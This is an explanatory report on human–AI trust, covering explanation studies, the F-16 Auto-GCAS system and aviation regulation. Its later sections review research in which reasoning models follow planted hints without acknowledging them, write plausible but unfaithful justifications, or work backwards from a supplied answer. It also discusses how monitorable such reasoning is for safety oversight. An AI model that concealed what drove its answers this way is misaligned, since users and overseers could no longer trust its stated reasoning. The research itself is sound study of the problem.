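In most of these experiments, participants never found out which answers were correct. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, think this understates how well teams can perform. They returned to the papers in the 2024 review and recorded which experiments gave participants the right answer after each case.

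| Support | Team against the better of the two | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations with feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

Teams with explanations fell short when people received no feedback. With feedback they may have come out ahead, although the interval includes zero. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help only when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. This is plausible, because someone who learns that a persuasive explanation led to a wrong answer can be more careful with the next one. But only 24 of the 370 results came from conditions with both explanations and feedback, and no experiment tested the effect of feedback by giving it to some people and not others.

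The 74 "studies" that Berger and colleagues count are the 74 papers already included in the 2024 review, which reported 106 experiments. Schemmer and colleagues instead counted each separate condition as a study, which gave them 44 studies in nine articles. Haag's review includes some of those articles. Because the reviews partly rely on the same experiments, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

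### The cost of checking

Explanations may matter in some cases even though their average effect is near zero. Schemmer and colleagues estimated that the true effect in a new study could lie between −0.59 and 0.74. The leading account of this variation is that explanations help when they make the AI's mistakes easier to detect. It starts from the common view, set out in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), that people overrely on an AI because they fail to verify its answers.

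Suppose an AI says that 8,633 is not a prime number. To check the answer alone, a person has to try one divisor after another. If the AI adds that 8,633 is 89 × 97, the person can check it with a single multiplication. If the AI instead adds that the number "has the typical structure of a composite", the explanation sounds informed but doesn't make the answer easier to check.

Deciding whether to check an answer involves the same trade-off as deciding whether to read the *Minecraft* robot's messages. If the AI is wrong with probability *e*, a check catches and fixes a mistake with probability *d*, and a right answer is worth *V*, then checking is worthwhile if *edV* is greater than the value of the time and effort it takes. A good explanation reduces that time and effort or raises *d*. A merely persuasive one makes people underestimate *e*, so they don't check.

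Differences in how easily people can check explanations could account for the results of Cohen and colleagues. A reader can compare a sentence about a law-school argument directly with the argument, but to check a sentence about a visual pattern, the reader has to turn the words back into shapes and compare those with the grid. The heat map showed which parts of a picture mattered, but not which rule the network had found. The puzzle network's probabilities helped by showing people which answers were most worth checking.

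Cohen and colleagues offer a closely related explanation, that people understand reasons more easily when these take the same form as the task, such as words for a verbal task and pictures for a visual one. They did not measure how long people spent checking or how hard people found it, so their experiments cannot distinguish between the two explanations. The puzzles and the law questions also differed in the AI, the number of options and the content of the explanations.

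Some further evidence supports the view that people rely too much on advice when it is hard to check. According to *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), earlier experiments linked overreliance to harder tasks and more elaborate explanations, both of which make checking more work. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams with AI agents. On part of the quiz, the players agreed on an answer, saw the suggestions and explanations of two agents, and then chose a final answer. Explanations that pointed to specific clues in the question helped people abandon wrong answers 12% more often.

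In one question, the team had to name the element halfway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. Boron is number 5 and fluorine is number 9, so the answer is number 7, nitrogen. One agent reasoned correctly but made an arithmetic mistake and answered carbon with 93% confidence. The other answered nitrogen with 87% confidence. Trusting the more confident agent would have led to the wrong answer, but the steps were easy to check. The team kept its own answer, nitrogen.

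Unlike the average team in the reviews, these players and the AI did better together than either did alone. The players also made fewer mistakes as the tournament went on. But Gor and colleagues found that they tended to trust explanations because of quotations and surface similarity to the question, whereas coherent reasoning and a good grasp of the question predicted whether an agent was right. A quotation can make an answer easier to check, but it can also merely make the answer look well supported.

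A weakness of this account is that people can fit it to any experiment's results afterwards, by assuming that a helpful explanation must have made checking easier and that an unhelpful one must not have. A proper test would measure how long people need to check each explanation and then predict, before the experiment, which ones will reduce overreliance.

### The case against explanations

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should stop using after-the-fact explanations to build users' trust in complex AI systems such as deep neural networks and language models. They do not object to models simple enough for people to read directly, like the decision trees in the *Minecraft* robot, and they accept that explanations help developers find faults.

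They argue that such an explanation usually relies on a simpler model that approximates the complex one. If the simple model matched the complex one perfectly, people would already understand the complex one and would need no explanation. If it doesn't match, the explanation is unfaithful in some cases, or nobody knows how faithful it is. Either way, they conclude, the explanation gives people no good reason to trust the system.

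The dilemma assumes that faithfulness is all or nothing. A simple model that agrees with the complex one in 95% of cases can be useful, but a user looking at a single answer can't tell whether it is among the other 5%. The objection is therefore strong against using explanations to decide how much to trust each answer, and weaker against using them to learn roughly how a system behaves.

The experiments further support the critics. Explanations add little to bare advice on average, and in the staged experiment they raised people's confidence without making them more accurate. Afroogh and colleagues would rather have experts in each field test an AI's answers against established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify how well it performs, so that people could rely on it without understanding it.

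Defenders of explanations can reply that some explanations let people check an AI's answer. If an AI says that 8,633 is 89 times 97, a person can multiply the two numbers without knowing how the AI found them. Similarly, readers could check ChatGPT-5's explanations against the question, whether or not the explanations described how it had reached its answer. But while such an explanation helps people decide whether to accept one answer, it doesn't help them predict where the AI will fail next.

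Certification also falls short, because a certificate can show that an AI is right 60% of the time but not which answers are wrong. Someone who knows only the average can do no better than follow the AI every time and score 60%. To score higher, people need information about the particular answer. Written explanations provided this information on the law questions, but on the puzzles the network's probabilities provided it without any explanation.

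Whether it is better to certify a very accurate AI and stop second-guessing it depends on how people check its answers. If they sometimes reject correct answers, they soon lose more correct answers than they gain by fixing wrong ones. If a check never leads them to reject a correct answer, *a* is 1, and the team's accuracy is *p* + (1 − *p*)*r*, which is never lower than the AI's own. An explanation that makes such a check quick is useful however accurate the AI is.

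## Automatic collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

A fighter pilot about to hit the ground has no time to check a machine's advice and may be unconscious, since hard turns can drain blood from the brain. Pilots can also lose track of which way is up. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of US Air Force aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

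Earlier systems only warned the pilot. They often gave false alarms and could not help a pilot who had passed out. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which the Air Force began installing in F-16s in September 2014, flies the aircraft itself. It acts at the last moment and gives no reasons, so it is a test of whether people need an explanation at the moment of action to trust a machine.

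### How the recovery works

Air Force Reserve Command and Lockheed Martin describe the main steps.

1. The system continuously predicts the aircraft's path from its navigation data and its known performance.
2. It compares that path with the terrain ahead, using an elevation map stored on board.
3. When the predicted path touches the terrain profile, the autopilot takes over.
4. The autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g, or five times the force of gravity.
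5. Once the aircraft is clear of the terrain, the pilot gets control back.

NASA, which helped develop the system, says it first warns the pilot and then locks the controls if the pilot does nothing. Lockheed Martin says pilots can override the system, so the lock cannot be absolute. The company also describes a student who passed out during training, regained consciousness while the system was recovering his F-16, and pulled harder on the stick himself.

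The timing of the third step is the difficult part. Suppose an aircraft is diving towards flat ground at speed *v* and angle *θ*. In a 5 g pull-up, about 1 g only offsets the aircraft's weight, so the remaining 4 g bends its path into roughly a circular arc. Before levelling off, the aircraft loses a height of about

*h* = (*v*² / 4*g*)(1 − cos *θ*)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 200 metres per second, it loses about 140 metres in a 30-degree dive and 510 metres in a 60-degree dive, not counting the time it takes to roll upright. A system that always acted at 510 metres would be just in time for the steep dive. In the shallow dive, it would interrupt the pilot almost four seconds before a recovery had to begin. Earlier designers had used height above the ground to judge whether a recovery came too early. The Auto-GCAS team used time instead.

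### Acting later than a competent pilot

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists Auto-GCAS's three design principles in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Putting collision avoidance last makes sense even for a safety system, because pilots can switch Auto-GCAS off, and then it prevents no crashes. If an earlier trigger raised the share of crashes it could prevent from 95% to 98%, the gain would disappear once pilots flew with it off for a little over 3% of the time.

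To find out how late the system had to act, test pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions and pulled up when they reached their comfort limit. Their anxiety ratings afterwards showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. The system has to act within the *nuisance budget*, which is the time between when pilots stop considering a recovery premature and the last moment when the aircraft's best recovery would still clear the ground.

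With this timing, the system also doesn't have to detect whether the pilot is unconscious. A pilot who is awake and well oriented would normally have pulled up already, so the lack of a response is a sign of trouble. But acting this late leaves only a small margin for error if the map or the predicted path is wrong.

Pilots also get a cue before the system acts. Two chevrons on the head-up display, which projects information into the pilot's forward view, move towards each other as a recovery approaches and meet when it is due. They show how close the system is to acting but not why. In the National Academies committee's terms, they provide transparency rather than an explanation.

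The late trigger and the chevrons make the system easy to predict. Pilots can expect it not to intervene in ordinary flying, and they can see when they are approaching the point where it would. They also know what it will do, because it performs the same wings-level pull-up they learn in training.

The system therefore has some of the congruence that Zacharias and colleagues want. It compares numbers with a map, whereas a pilot looks at the hillside, but its designers based the timing on pilots' behaviour and chose a familiar manoeuvre. Pilots can therefore predict well when the system will act from their own sense of when to pull up. Maia was a much less predictable partner for chess players, although its designers had trained it to imitate them.

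### What pilots said about it

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base in California after an online survey. The pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also mentioned its reliability in tests, the chevrons and the familiar manoeuvre.

These pilots had seen the system work many times, unlike most operational pilots. Mark Skoog of NASA, who co-wrote the paper, had also spent years finding support for the system. A colleague quoted by Service to America Medals, an awards programme for US federal employees, called him "a traveling salesman" for it. The interviews may still be accurate, but his involvement is a reason to look for evidence from pilots with less connection to the project.

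A larger study followed F-16 pilots in operational units from 2015 to 2018. Lyons (2021) summarises the results in *Trust Research in AFRL*, a presentation on the Air Force Research Laboratory's work.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey responses | 142 | 100 | 77 |
| Interviews | 168 | 131 | 103 |
| Trust | Highly variable, moderate at best | Moderate to high | Very high and universal |
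| Activation rate | About 10% | About 20% | About 34% |

Lyons links the rise in the activation rate to pilots' growing direct experience, so the rate appears to be the share of pilots who had experienced an automatic recovery.

In the first year, pilots knew little about the system, and early errors made them uncertain about it. Some units flew with it switched off. In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) analysed that year's interviews and found that pilots generally received the system well. Healthy scepticism, reliable performance and a belief that faults came from the hardware shaped their trust. Lyons likewise says that technical information and how pilots accounted for the early errors were important. Explanations therefore had a role in building trust, but pilots received them on the ground.

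Stories of saved pilots spread through the squadrons. Lyons calls the rescue of the unconscious student a tipping point. The aircraft's head-up display recorded that rescue on video. Pilots also gained experience by using a related function that lets them start the same kind of recovery themselves. By the third year, the system was part of their training curriculum.

A new kind of nuisance activation caused growing concern in the second year. Trust still rose in the third year, when a fix was on the way but not yet delivered. Lyons says that pilots could understand and predict the problem and had some control over the system's behaviour. A fault that people understand may therefore damage trust less than an unexplained one, as long as they can predict it and do something about it.

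It is hard to tell how much of the increase in trust came from the system's performance. Fewer pilots took part each year, and those who stayed interested may have viewed the system more favourably. The researchers also influenced the system they were studying by passing their findings to engineers, who used them to improve it. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* says that the researchers were working to improve pilots' trust and reliance, though it also mentions aiming to reduce whatever undermines calibration.

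Ho and colleagues concluded that pilots trusted the system appropriately, but "very high and universal" trust is not necessarily calibrated. A dramatic video of the system working does not show how often it fails. A better test would compare pilots' expectations with the system's performance in particular conditions, and record when pilots switched the system off and whether they had good reason to.

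The chevrons could encourage risky flying. Pilots are meant to fly with Auto-GCAS as they did before they had it, but a pilot who can see exactly how much room is left may be tempted to use that room. Lyons and colleagues raised this possibility with the test pilots in mind, and Ho and colleagues found that the cue could change how operational pilots fly. By the third year, pilots were using the chevrons in training and operations for strafing (diving to fire at targets on the ground). The chevrons may have made strafing safer by showing pilots when to pull up, or they may have led pilots to pull up later, and Lyons gives no figures that would settle the question.

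### Counting the saves

In December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli business credited Auto-GCAS with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. One of the aircraft must have carried two people. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports the same figures.

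These are the manufacturer's numbers. An Air Force count from April 2022, reported in The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022), also listed 12 F-16s saved, along with three F-22s. The public F-16 total has apparently not changed in more than four years, perhaps because the system has saved no more F-16s or because nobody has updated the figure.

Either way, the count is strong evidence that the system can save lives but poor evidence of how reliable it is. To judge its reliability, pilots would also need to know how many crashes it failed to prevent and how often it took over unnecessarily, and the counts include neither. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says that the system can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 crashes of this kind. Lyons and colleagues more cautiously describe it as designed to prevent up to 98% of historical incidents.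 This estimate is based on past crashes, so it could be too high if future crashes happen in different ways.

Auto-GCAS is easy to explain. A pilot can learn in a few minutes that it compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map and acts when the two meet. The case shows that people don't need an explanation at the moment of action, but not that they could have managed without any understanding of how the system works. The pilots had a track record, the chevrons, training and technical information all at once, and no study separated the effects of these.

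### From fixed rules to a learned pilot

The X-62A is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for experiments. In December 2022, AI systems flew it as part of DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, and in September 2023 the AI-flown X-62A practised dogfighting against an F-16 with a human pilot. The AI systems had learned much of their flying in simulation. Safety pilots on board the X-62A could take over, but DARPA reported that they did not need to during the dogfights.

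Auto-GCAS has one job and one basic manoeuvre, but a system that flies a dogfight has to choose a new action many times a second in response to an opponent who is trying to mislead it. Designers cannot reduce such a system's behaviour to a single boundary and show that boundary on a display with two chevrons. They could give pilots a forecast of the system's next turn, but the forecast might be out of date as soon as the opponent reacted.

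The programme also tried to measure trust from pilots' behaviour and bodily responses, which Lyons and colleagues' interviews could not do. Before the X-62A flights, researchers put sensors in the cockpit of an L-29, a small jet trainer. A pilot in the front seat carried out the AI's flying instructions, while another in the back experienced the flight as if the AI were in control. The sensors recorded the back-seat pilot's physical responses, which might show whether that pilot trusted the AI.

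Such measurements can pick up unease that a pilot doesn't report. But a racing heart may come from a hard turn as easily as from distrust, and a pilot who keeps checking the instruments may be doing the job well. To measure calibration, researchers would also need to know whether the pilots became more watchful when the AI was more likely to make a mistake.

The X-62A's flight record was also very short. DARPA reported 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. Even if all 21 had gone perfectly under identical conditions, the true failure rate could still have been as high as 13% per flight (at the 95% confidence level). The conditions were not identical, because the programme made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over the same period, which makes the earlier flights weaker evidence about the later system.

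Some of the design principles behind Auto-GCAS could still carry over. Engineers can learn from users when an intervention seems premature, let people practise with the system before they need it, and measure missed dangers separately from unnecessary interventions. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (2025) evaluates a NASA system for light aircraft on these two measures, which it calls protection and nuisance. Engineers can also pair a learned system with a simple fixed-rule system that takes over near the ground. The pilot would then have good reason to expect the aircraft to avoid hitting the ground, though this would not be a reason to trust the AI's tactics.

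### What civil regulators ask for

Civil aviation regulators do not normally oversee military test flights, but they face the same question about learned systems in airliners and control towers. In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning that distinguishes the explanations developers and accident investigators need from those a pilot or controller needs during operations.

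For explanations during operations, EASA asks designers to work out which outputs need explaining and to present the reasons clearly, with a suitable level of detail. Users should be able to ask for more detail. The timing should depend on how urgent the situation is and what the user needs. This allows for a system like Auto-GCAS, which gives pilots a cue before it acts, while pilots learn the reasons for its actions in training.

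The guidance sorts systems by how they share work with people.

| Level | Relationship between person and machine |
|---|---|
| 1A | The machine presents information, and the person interprets it and decides. |
| 1B | The machine also helps the person choose a decision or action. |
| 2A | The machine carries out assigned tasks towards the person's goal and reports on them. |
| 2B | The person and the machine pursue a shared goal and can change their plan and division of tasks as they go. |

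The first two levels are forms of assistance, and EASA calls the other two human–AI teaming. Communication matters most at level 2B, where the person and the machine need a common picture of the situation and a way to settle disagreements about what to do. This is close to the shared understanding that Zacharias and colleagues hoped to get from cognitive congruence. Level 3 covers more autonomous systems, which the 2024 guidance leaves for later.

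In November 2025, EASA began turning this approach into formal rules with a proposal on AI trustworthiness. It covers levels 1 and 2 and addresses both human factors and technical assurance. Explainability would be one part of the case for approving a system, alongside evidence about its data, its testing and the conditions in which it can operate safely, so explainability could not make up for poor test results.

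The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is warier of the language of teaming. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, it tells engineers and regulators to avoid personifying AI and to treat it as a system that people design and operate. One reason is that people who describe a machine as a crew member may start to assign it responsibilities that only its designers, operators or human crew can bear.

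The warning also applies to trust, because people who think of a machine as a colleague may expect it to notice when something is wrong, as a human colleague would. Auto-GCAS would not detect a mistake in its own elevation map. F-16 pilots can rely on it without assuming it has judgement, because they know the one thing it does and roughly when it will do it.

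## Language models that write out their reasoning

Unlike Auto-GCAS, which has a single function, a language model uses the same network to answer questions about law, medicine or chess, and nobody can sum up its behaviour in a sentence or two. Many of these models now write a page or more of working before they answer, in which they try an approach, correct a slip and start again, all in ordinary sentences. This working appears to provide both the cognitive congruence that Zacharias and colleagues wanted and an explanation, but it does so only if the sentences report what produced the answer.

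### How the text affects the answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the network processes the question and everything written so far in a single pass through its layers, and returns a probability for every possible next token. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A reasoning model is a language model trained, largely by rewarding correct answers, to write out its working at length before answering. Researchers call this working a *chain of thought*.

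Writing out its reasoning can improve a model's answer because the written steps become part of its input. One pass through the model's layers can do only a limited amount of computation. To multiply 89 by 97, a model can write that 89 × 100 is 8,900 and 89 × 3 is 267, then subtract the second number from the first in later passes to get 8,633.

A model that writes out its reasoning still has the question in its input when it produces the answer. A remark in the question can therefore affect the answer directly, or bias the written reasoning towards one option without being mentioned there. Each pass through the model also involves steps that don't appear in the text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. It answered "Austin" without writing any steps,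 but its internal activity included a representation of Texas that linked Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas activity with activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

How much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning varies by task. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes 2023 experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. These changes affected the answers much more on some tasks than on others.

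Afroogh and colleagues criticise explanations that come from a second, simpler model. A chain of thought is more likely to be faithful, because the model that gives the answer also writes the reasoning on the way to it. But the written reasoning can help cause the answer and still leave out other causes.

### The hint test

Researchers can rarely list everything that influenced a model's answer, but they can add one influence themselves and check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. The usual test has four steps.

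1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a note that a professor favours B.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how often the written reasoning acknowledges the hint in those cases.

In an invented example, a model answers 1,000 questions with and without a hint, and switches to the hinted option on 200 of them. Its reasoning acknowledges the hint in 50 of those 200 cases, so the acknowledgement rate, which excludes the other 800 questions, is 25%.

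Some switches may be accidental, because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. If 20 of the 200 would have happened without the hint, and the reasoning mentions the hint in none of those 20, then the hint caused only 180 switches and the rate is 50 out of 180, or about 28%. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) runs each question 200 to 500 times per condition to deal with this problem. *CRoS* (2026) uses open-ended questions, on which a model is less likely to give the hinted answer by chance.

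If a model's written reasoning rarely mentions the planted hint, that is good evidence that the reasoning leaves out something important. Frequent mentions are weaker evidence of faithfulness, because the reasoning may still omit influences that nobody planted.

### How often models mention the hint

Young traces the method to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023). They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, or worked examples in which the position of the correct answer followed a pattern. These features shifted the models' answers, but the written explanations did not mention them.

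In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) applied the test to models trained to reason at length. As Young reports, they used six kinds of hint and found acknowledgement rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so length did not indicate faithfulness.

Young then tested 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 exam and graduate-level science questions. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little relation to model size. They varied just as much with the hint and with how the text was judged. Young's main judge was another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, which decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Another procedure first searched for telltale phrases and passed only the unclear cases to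 three other models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
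| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap for the professor's hint is large enough to change the conclusion. Reasoning can pass the phrase search because it mentions the professor, even if it supports the professor's answer on other grounds and never states that the hint affected the choice. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, nearly twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A model's percentage is therefore hard to interpret without the wording of the hint and the rule for counting a mention.

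People who read only the final answer learn even less. Using a rougher method, a keyword count, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the written reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation may be that short answers leave out most of the reasoning. In either case, the reader misses the hint.

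The newest measurements are in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026). The researchers gave 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, questions that each model could usually answer correctly, and planted a wrong answer as a hint in data around the question. Their measure is the share of all questions on which a model gives the hinted answer without acknowledging the hint, minus the share on which it gives the same answer with no hint. In the invented example, the measure is 15% minus 2%, or 0.13.

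The 11 models scored from 0.03 (GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron3-120B) to 0.38 (GPT-5.5). These scores cannot be compared with acknowledgement rates, because a model can score low by ignoring hints. Gemini 3 Flash followed hints most often but ranked in the middle for leaving them unmentioned, while GPT-5.5, which left them unmentioned most often, followed them only moderately often.

### Faithful reasons and plausible ones

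Dhoot and colleagues also show how training can make reasoning more persuasive and less faithful. They tested four versions of OLMo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from several stages of its training. They gave each version 100 questions with a planted answer, asking each question 20 times.

One version was trained mainly to imitate worked examples. It followed 19% of the hints, and after a correction for chance, its reasoning failed to acknowledge 43% of the hints it followed. It often derived the right answer, noted the conflict with the hint, and then chose the hinted answer anyway. In one case it wrote, "I'll go with B, but I'm not sure why". The next version was also trained on which of two responses is better. It followed fewer hints, 15%, but left 57% of those unacknowledged. On a physics question, it reinterpreted the wording in a way that led to the hinted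 answer, and presented this interpretation as the key to the problem.

The earlier text is faithful, although it gives a poor reason for choosing B. The later one gives a sensible-sounding reason that hides the hint's influence. A reader who judges explanations by how sensible they sound will prefer the later one and learn less about when the model goes wrong.

The case covers a single model family, and training can also have the opposite effect. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a model was trained on arithmetic problems with hints that were right 75% of the time. Under ordinary training, it followed wrong hints more and more often, but its reasoning seldom mentioned them. Each of four changes to the training made it mention the hints substantially more often. So developers can train models to disclose a shortcut, at least in arithmetic, but they have to know which shortcut to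 look for.

### Harder problems

Defenders of written reasoning reply that the hint test uses hints that are too easy to follow. A model can copy a planted answer in a single pass, so it doesn't need to write about doing so. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) argued that when a task requires more intermediate steps than a model can do in one pass, the model has to write some of them down, where people can read them.

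To test this, Dhoot and colleagues replaced the planted letter with a calculation. One hint was (X + D) mod 4, where each letter stands for its place in the alphabet, counting from zero. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, and dividing by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which corresponds to option C. For most models, the rate of following such hints without mentioning them fell close to chance. GPT-5.5's rate dropped from 0.38 to 0.05. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of the hints, but its reasoning almost always showed the calculation.

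The result supports the reply, with two complications. A model may ignore a difficult hint because it can't decode the hint, or because working through the steps makes it less likely to accept the wrong answer, and the experiment can't distinguish these explanations. The models also often wrote out calculations they could have done without writing. Necessity therefore doesn't explain all the openness Dhoot and colleagues observed. Some of it may be a habit from training, which further training could change.

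Which problems are hard also depends on the model. Most models needed written steps to find the remainder when the product of two large numbers is divided by 4, but Opus 4.8 was almost as accurate without them. The task is easier than it looks, since only the last two digits of each number matter. If stronger models can do more in a single pass, they will need to write out their reasoning for fewer problems.

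Safety researchers often want the text to reveal signs of misconduct early enough for someone to step in, even if it doesn't give a full explanation. They call this property *monitorability*. Young cites Baker and colleagues' argument that reasoning can remain useful for this even when it is not fully faithful. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

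### Checking the text against internal activity

The hint test uses only the model's inputs and outputs. Researchers with access to the network can also compare the written reasoning with the network's internal activity. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They stopped the reasoning at many points and tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways.

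- A *probe*, a small classifier trained on the network's internal activity, predicted which of four options the model would choose.
- The model itself had to answer immediately, without finishing its reasoning.
- Another language model read the text so far and reported which option, if any, the reasoning had settled on.

If the probe can identify the answer long before a reader can, the text does not yet show a conclusion that is already available inside the model. This happened often on exam questions that mainly require recall. On graduate-level science questions, the probe's accuracy and the reader's rose at more similar rates. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between these rates, where zero means they match. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 0.435 and 0.227, so the gap was smaller on the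 harder questions but did not disappear.

The researchers also stopped the reasoning once the probe's confidence was high enough, which cut the text by up to 80% on the recall questions and 30% on the science questions, with similar accuracy. Much of the text on easy questions therefore did little to improve the answer. But some of the reasoning was genuine, since passages in which the text changed direction appeared almost only in responses where the probe also registered a large shift, though not reliably at the same moment.

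This method shows when an answer becomes available but not why the model favors it. A model could settle on B early because of a planted hint or because it had learned the relevant fact, and the probe would detect B in both cases. An early answer also doesn't make the later text false, since people who are sure of an answer may still write out their working to check it. The results depend on the type of probe, as a simpler one that used one token at a time did little better than chance. The task also had only four possible answers, which made it much easier than identifying a plan or a motive.

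Lindsey and colleagues' method gets closer to the reasons. They build a replacement model that imitates the original with components that are easier to interpret, trace which components influence which, and then alter the corresponding activity in the original to see whether its output changes as predicted. The Texas experiment was one such check. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a summary of the work, describes a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku referred to using a calculator, while the trace indicated that it had guessed. When the researchers supplied an expected solution and asked the model to double-check it, the trace indicated that the model had worked backwards from that solution to produce steps that it presented as a justification.

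Such a trace can expose a plausible but unfaithful account. However, Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. The replacement model is an imperfect copy of the original, and the published examples are cases where the method worked. Afroogh and colleagues' objection to simpler stand-in models applies here too, although the experiments on the original model partly address it. Like heat maps, these tools are mainly useful to developers.

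### What longer explanations do to readers

Most users can judge a language model's answer only by its words. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people do this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025. In the study, 301 people read answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions and estimated the probability that each was correct. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o.

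The researchers measured how well people's confidence separated the models' right answers from wrong ones. The score is the probability that people are more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. With the models' ordinary explanations, people scored about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal probabilities for their answers scored 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained useful information about the models' reliability that the explanations did not convey.

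In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third kind gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure", with no reasons. People were most confident after long explanations and least confident when given no reasons. But long explanations made them no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons.

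These readers had difficulty checking what they read. On the multiple-choice questions, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they changed its answer, their new answer was right 33% of the time, while the model's original answer was right 39% of the time. This may be why written explanations did not help them the way they helped people answering Cohen and colleagues' law questions, which readers could check without specialist knowledge.

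People did respond to expressions of doubt. Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal probability, with "I am not sure" for low values and "I am sure" for high ones. In these cases, people's confidence followed the model's accuracy more closely, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation using responses the researchers had already collected, but it suggests that a short, accurate statement of the model's confidence can do more for calibrated trust than a long explanation.

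The models in Steyvers and colleagues' study wrote their explanations after choosing an answer, so these were not chains of thought. All three models are also now old. The reasoning in Young's tests was far longer than these explanations, with a median of 827 to 3,818 tokens depending on the model. Readers might find more mistakes in a longer text, or they might skim it and come away impressed. Steyvers and colleagues' results can't show which.

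Seeing a machine's reasons can sometimes improve people's judgement. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, cites a study by von Zahn and colleagues in which explanations helped people decide what to delegate to a machine by showing where its reasoning differed from their own. Koch suggests asking people to make a prediction before they see the machine's reasons. This requires them to know enough about the subject, which many of Steyvers and colleagues' participants did not.

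## Proofs and programs too long for people to check

A patient reader could get through most of the written reasoning in Young's tests, but nobody could have kept up with the million lines of code one engineer had Claude write in eleven days in May 2026, or with the mathematics an OpenAI model produced that autumn. People accepted much of this work without reading it because they could check the result in other ways.

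### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says they form 372 families of related results or alternative proofs, and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) says the company claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%.

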